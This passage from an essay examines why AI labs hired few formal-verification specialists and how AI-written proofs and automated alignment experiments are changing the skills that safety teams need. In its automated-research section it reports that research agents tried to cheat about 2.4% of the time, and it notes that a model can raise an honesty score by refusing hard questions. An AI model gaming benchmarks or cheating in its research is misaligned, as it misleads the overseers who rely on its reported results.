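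An unfilled vacancy at the foundation would be weak evidence that verification experts were scarce, because the foundation might have had qualified people in mind, or even made an offer, and lost them over pay. A successful hire would show that at least one expert cared enough about the agenda to accept lower pay. Neither outcome would be strong evidence of whether a frontier lab could hire such experts, since a lab could have offered twice the foundation's highest salary within its normal pay scale.

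### Theorists at the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer, looked instead for complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires. Geoffrey Irving had moved there from Google DeepMind, and its alignment team continued his work on debate. Researchers use complexity theory to show that an honest debater can beat a dishonest one without needing vastly more computing power. Complexity theorists prove theorems, but most write their proofs for human readers and have no particular need for Lean or Isabelle.

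The institute did much of its search for theorists through grants. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers, with individual grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its topics included complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cryptography. As with ARIA's grants, professors could take part without leaving their universities. This is probably the easiest way to get established theorists to work on alignment, and the institute doesn't have to compete with the labs on salary.

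Anthropic was one of the fund's backers, so it was willing to help pay for mathematical work on alignment at universities while its own advertisements for alignment researchers asked for experience running experiments on models. That is what one would expect of a lab that saw some value in theory but did not want to build a team around it. Shah, at Google DeepMind, similarly preferred outside collaborations.

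The AI Security Institute's own vacancies looked much more like the labs'. In October 2026 it listed eight openings, half of them invitations to express interest. Of the two in its alignment and alignment red-teaming groups, one was to lead work on the risks of AI agents, and the other was for a research engineer or scientist to test alignment methods by attacking them. None of the eight titles mentioned theory, mathematics or formal methods. The institute may already have had the theorists it wanted, or it may have preferred to fund them through grants. Eight titles from one day are too few to show which, and one of the jobs, research director, could easily go to someone with a theoretical background.

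Complexity theorists are also a poor substitute for the people the provable-safety agenda needs. A theorist can prove that a debate method works under stated assumptions, but someone else would have to check that the software follows the method and that a particular trained model meets the assumptions. The institute's grants show that a public body could pay for more mathematical research on alignment, but not whether a lab could have hired four people to verify the program that guards its model weights.

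### Lean experts at Google DeepMind

One frontier lab, Google DeepMind, engaged several proof-assistant experts at once to work on mathematics. Its AlphaProof system, described in a 2025 *Nature* paper, learns by trial and error to write proofs in the proof assistant Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a separate system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard.

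Google Research's staff profile of Pushmeet Kohli gives a partial list of 34 co-authors on the paper. At least six were known contributors to mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean: Eric Wieser, Oliver Nash, Paul Lezeau, Salvatore Mercuri, Calle Sönne and Bhavik Mehta. Authorship does not show who had a permanent job, and some of them may have worked on the project part-time or for a limited period. Still, the lab could bring together half a dozen such people when it had a use for them.

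They had skills that a machine-learning researcher would often lack. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a computer had translated into Lean, and such a translation can look right but be wrong. For example, "every number is larger than the number before it" might become

for every natural number n, n − 1 < n.

Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. For n = 0, the statement becomes 0 < 0, which is false. An experienced Lean user would spot this quickly and add the condition n > 0. Someone who had only trained language models might conclude that the model was bad at easy problems.

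This is the same kind of mistake as in the midpoint program, where the algebra was right but the machine's arithmetic was different. People who are good at finding such mistakes would be useful to a safety team that had to write specifications. They would still have to learn new things, because a mathematician who has formalised a theorem about prime numbers may not have modelled an operating system or thought about what an attacker might do. But six people who already knew Lean would have been a good start for a team, given a few months of training and an experienced verification engineer to guide them.

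Kohli had once run DeepMind's group for verifying neural networks, and he later led the science unit that produced AlphaProof, a project with several Lean experts. Olympiad mathematics, unlike AI safety, gave him fairly precise problem statements and a proof checker that could show at once whether a model had succeeded. Dalrymple said in ARIA's November 2025 interview that frontier companies were eager for new and difficult tasks on which to train models, and suggested proofs about software as one source. It is also harder for a model to get a wrong answer past a proof checker than past a set of tests.

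By 2025 the labs also had to compete with start-ups for people with these skills. Harmonic and Axiom, which were building AI to prove mathematical theorems, raised $100 million and $64 million that year. Companies that use AI to verify software, such as Theorem, needed some of the same expertise. Lean experts therefore had more employers to choose from than in 2020, when a lab would have faced little competition from start-ups. The funding totals don't show what individual employees earned, and much of the money would have gone on computing power.

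Such competition would have hurt universities and nonprofits the most. A foundation that pays at most $180,000 cannot match the salaries at a well-funded start-up, but a frontier lab usually can. Even if most employers could no longer afford verification experts, that would not explain why the richest employers left them out of their safety teams. In 2025, a Google DeepMind safety team that wanted a Lean expert could first have asked to borrow one from Kohli's unit.

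## How AI-written proofs and experiments change the skills needed

By late 2026, a safety team that wanted a machine-checked proof could have AI write it instead of borrowing a person to do so. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a multi-year community effort in 2024 to produce such a proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude completed the work in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

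The 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem establishes a statement that fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Safety teams rarely start from such a clear statement, so making proofs easier to produce helps them less than it helps mathematicians. But it does make it easier to tell why labs hired few formal-methods specialists. If the reason was a shortage of specialists rather than weak demand for their work, we would expect labs to start new verification projects once AI can write the proofs.

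### Proofs for 123 libraries

Within weeks, on 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the verification start-up Theorem. The work came from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what attackers could do with AI models. Anthropic said that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer sufficient.

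All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. A computer that tries 10,000 inputs a second gets through about 3 × 10¹¹ in a year. There are 1.1 × 10¹² possible five-byte inputs, so a bug can survive years of fuzzing. Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes.

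EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* reports that Anthropic turned each fuzz test's expected outcome into a mathematical property of the compiled program, the machine code that a processor runs. The property was that the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion (a check the programmer built in) or a memory error such as reading past the end of a list. Claude wrote a proof, and the trusted core of Rocq checked it. In some cases Claude had to patch a bug first. Claude found no proof for some programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

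The guarantee covers only programs that run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use other processor designs, and the proofs do not cover the different machine code that the same source code compiles into for those designs. The proofs also apply only to the 239 entry points where the chosen fuzz tests call a library. Even where they apply, a library can satisfy the property but work badly. For example, a decompression library that always returned a blank file would pass unless the fuzz test compared the contents.

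The proofs are 180 million lines long according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Even at the lower figure, someone who read 1,000 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 90 years to read them. Nobody has to, because Rocq checks the proofs. But people do have to check the parts that Rocq doesn't, including the models of the processor and Linux and the statement of the property being proved.

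The project took a few weeks. If all 15 listed authors had worked on it full-time for four weeks, that would be a little over one person-year. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, although it established far more about the one program it covered. The project's authors were also unusually well qualified. They included Nickolai Zeldovich, who had built verified file systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Dino Distefano, who had helped create Infer, a tool that uses logic to find memory errors in code.

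Specification was unusually easy here because the fuzz tests already existed and "must not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program. A safety team verifying the program that confines an AI agent would have to write most of the specification from scratch.

### The founders of Theorem

Jason Gross, one of Theorem's two founders, is the kind of specialist the labs' safety teams did not advertise for. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, he earned a doctorate at MIT on making proof-based software work at scale and joined Rocq's core development team. He also helped write verified cryptographic code that Google's Chrome browser uses. Rajashree Agrawal, the other founder, is a machine-learning research engineer who trains the models that write the proofs, so the company began with a pairing that a lab could have tried itself.

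Gross estimated that the cryptography project took 15 person-years. He told VentureBeat, in *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, that engineers with doctorates used to write such proofs, but "Now, AI writes all of it." Theorem then had four employees and had just raised $6 million. It had also found a bug that Anthropic's testing had missed, which may have helped it win the lab's confidence.

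He was already well known to AI safety researchers. He interned at MIRI in 2019 and joined its research staff in 2021, and the MATS page *Jason Gross* lists him as a mentor whose team formalises explanations of how neural networks behave. Like Kumar, he had a link to MIRI before he worked with a frontier lab. This fits the hiring-channels explanation, though Anthropic could also have picked Theorem because few companies did this work.

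As a MATS mentor, Gross offered projects aimed at guarantees as well as more applied ones. He is therefore close to the formal-methods mentor in the test proposed earlier. The result of that test depends on whether labs later hire his fellows to keep working on proofs.

### A sorting routine that loses items

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that the result is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The company notices and adds a requirement, then another. Each row of the table keeps the requirements above it.

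| Requirement added | A program that meets all requirements so far | Its result for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in order | Return an empty list | (nothing) |
| It is as long as the original | Return a zero for every item | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains only numbers from the original | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
| It contains every number from the original | Keep one of each, then add copies of the smallest | 1, 1, 3 |
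| Each number appears as often as in the original | Sort the list | 1, 3, 3 |

An AI could prove that each of these programs meets its specification, and Rocq would accept all five proofs. But the fourth program still drops a 3, and its output would look correct on most test lists without repeated numbers.

Even the last specification is complete only for plain numbers. If a program sorts hospital patients by urgency, two equally urgent patients can change places. The hospital surely wants whoever arrived first to stay ahead, but the specification doesn't require it. Better proof-writing doesn't help, because the mistake is in the specification. An AI can suggest missing requirements, and a good AI would suggest this one, but someone who knows the hospital has to confirm them.

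### The work left for people

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification much cheaper. A model would write proofs, and a proof checker would reject the invalid ones until the model produced a valid one. No such checker exists to reject a specification that fails to capture what the system is supposed to do.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs, and was the main human bottleneck. The company spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them and compare them with the original paper. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved to specifying, modelling and choosing the right assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with those tasks and so has a commercial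 interest in that conclusion, but Succinct was describing its own difficulties.

Deciding which parts of a system to cover is also hard. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it was working with another company, Nethermind, to verify all the core components of a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. The following May the Ethereum Foundation published an article about a bug in that machine. Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proofs had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. A customer who read only the announcement could easily have expected the proofs to cover more.

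The skills that remain scarce are turning a vague goal into exact requirements, modelling the environment a program runs in, and reading a formal definition closely enough to see what it leaves out. Formal-methods specialists practise all three, but so do some security engineers and designers of safety-critical machinery. Years of experience getting the proof assistant Isabelle to accept difficult lemmas are worth less than they were. Galois's *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described an earlier stage, when Claude could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert as its "project manager".

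This also changes the estimate of how many people a lab would need. One of Theorem's customers had a 1,500-page description of a data format. Theorem reduced it to an executable specification of a few hundred lines, and its AI produced 16,000 lines of code and checked them against it. The customer put the code to use without anyone reviewing it by hand. If the specification had 400 lines, the ratio is 1 to 40, and half a million lines of code would need

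500,000 ÷ 40 = 12,500 lines of specification.

If a specialist could settle 20 lines a day (an invented rate), the job would take 625 working days, or about three person-years, compared with 1,150 person-years at the seL4 team's rate. That estimate may be too low, because a data format is far easier to specify than a lab's training software. But even if the job took ten times as long, a lab could hire enough people to do it.

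The arithmetic supports the scarcity explanation in one respect, since proofs were too laborious and Anthropic took them up soon after they required less work. But employers also have less demand for a method that takes so much labor. *Formal methods and the future of programming*, published by the trading firm Jane Street in June 2026, opens with its author recalling 25 years of telling people that the firm was not interested in formal methods. The firm had plenty of money and many programmers with a taste for mathematical languages, so it could probably have hired specialists. An employer can sensibly refuse a method that takes 20 person-years per program and want it when it takes a few weeks. A lab manager who saw no use for proofs in 2022 may have been judging them by the labor they required then.

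However, the October project verified other people's software, and cheap proofs leave Hatfield-Dodds's main objections standing.

### Experiments without experimenters

AI has also begun to do the work that the labs hired most of their safety researchers to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent worked on one failure: it searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the scores and tried again.

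Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) used scores from public benchmarks, including three for privacy violations. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a method raises a model's honesty from 60% to 90% of cases, it has closed 30 of the missing 40 points, or 75% of the gap.

The best methods reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general ability. The improvements held on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then asked 28 experienced people to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and these people's methods did worse than the agents' best. Agents that started from human ideas did no better than those that started from their own.

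The experts in this comparison were rushed, with at most eight hours for a problem that might normally take a researcher months. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) later gave people more time. It set eight machine-learning problems and allowed 40 hours of computing within an overall limit of 120 hours. Human and AI participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard to beat.

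The expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach a comparable score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model run cost about a thirtieth as much as paying the expert. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems, one of which the model refused to attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and answers that were easy to check.

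If AI can run much of the labs' backlog of experiments for a thirtieth of the price, the labs need fewer Iterators, the fast experimenters they had wanted most, or can run many more experiments with the ones they have. Cotton-Barratt (2026) calls empirical alignment research the most obvious fit for the abilities AI is now gaining, in *Three types of automated alignment work*.

A model can raise its score on an honesty benchmark by refusing to answer difficult questions, just as the sorting program met its specification by emptying its list. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured general ability and used tests that the agents had not trained for. The agents tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026), so someone also has to check how they got their results. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul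 expects people to keep choosing which scores are worth raising, working out what could go wrong and making sense of surprises.

### Choosing what to study

AI is weaker at judging research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for empirical safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred. They estimated that another experienced researcher would agree with 77% of these choices. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with 60%.

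Guessing would get 46 right on average. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so it may have done hardly better than guessing. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the model had also had too little chance to think. More effort might have raised both scores.

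Test-takers also score higher when they agree with people who already work in the field. The proposals are all empirical, so the test cannot show whether a person or an AI would recognise a good verification project. A lab that chose staff this way would select people who share its researchers' opinions, which is how teams stay narrow according to the hiring-channels explanation.

Studies outside AI safety have found that AI is better at some parts of research than others, but they differ on which parts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found nearly the opposite. It gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with human papers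 published in 2026. The models proposed much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers, but seldom the same concrete approaches. Reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI also thought the AI ones less likely to succeed.

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. A proposal may match no 2026 paper because it is bad or because nobody else thought of it, although reviewers in *IdeaTaste* gave the unmatched proposals the lowest marks. On present evidence, people who choose problems well are harder to replace than people who run experiments quickly. But AI gained its advantage in designing experiments less than a year ago, and it could gain one in judgement too.

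### Forecasts and job posts

Employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 predicted that Connectors would become more valuable within two years. A year later, the change is visible in how some programmes choose people, but hardly at all in the skills labs list in job advertisements.

MATS has started to test applicants' judgement. According to its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 of some 600 applicants who reached the third stage of empirical research selection for summer 2026 took an exercise in assessing a hypothetical research direction. Graders used the label "Cheated" for applicants who misused AI tools. Google DeepMind, however, expected candidates to use coding agents in its engineering interviews that year. The two rules are compatible if employers now assume that AI will write the code and want to see how well candidates think without it. Anthropic gave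 a similar reason for its new residency: it hoped to attract people who could frame a research agenda.

The advertisements may be out of date. Anthropic wrote its list of skills before the strongest results on automated experiments and proofs, which date from August to October 2026, and companies tend to reuse old advertisements. The employers' two-year forecast runs until late 2027, so it is too early to say that it was wrong.

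The labs did not ask for skill in specification or verification in any of the safety posts examined earlier. Of the teams that have sought these skills, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team comes closest to being a safety team, and it got them at least partly by working with Theorem. An employer might do this because it can't hire specialists, or because it wants them for a single project. Labs may also find that their existing engineers can manage without specialists. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code product at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalise part of the company's software in Lean, and got 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus thought this was an excellent way to find bugs, but added that it does not establish whether the code is correct.

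Employers elsewhere are competing for these skills much more openly. Theorem advertised two posts at $300,000 to $500,000 on the website of Y Combinator, the investor that helped start it. Both required at least three years' experience. The top salary is the same as Anthropic's for alignment researchers and nearly three times what the Beneficial AI Foundation had offered a verification scientist. Theorem also needs machine-learning engineers, so these salaries only roughly indicate what employers will pay for verification skills.

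Another start-up, &Truth, raised $70 million in October 2026 to build tools that check code and produce proofs in Lean. The money came from AI-safety and venture-capital investors, according to *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026). TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* names Clark Barrett of Stanford as a founder. Barrett is a prominent supporter of the guaranteed safe AI agenda and co-wrote the 2024 paper on it.
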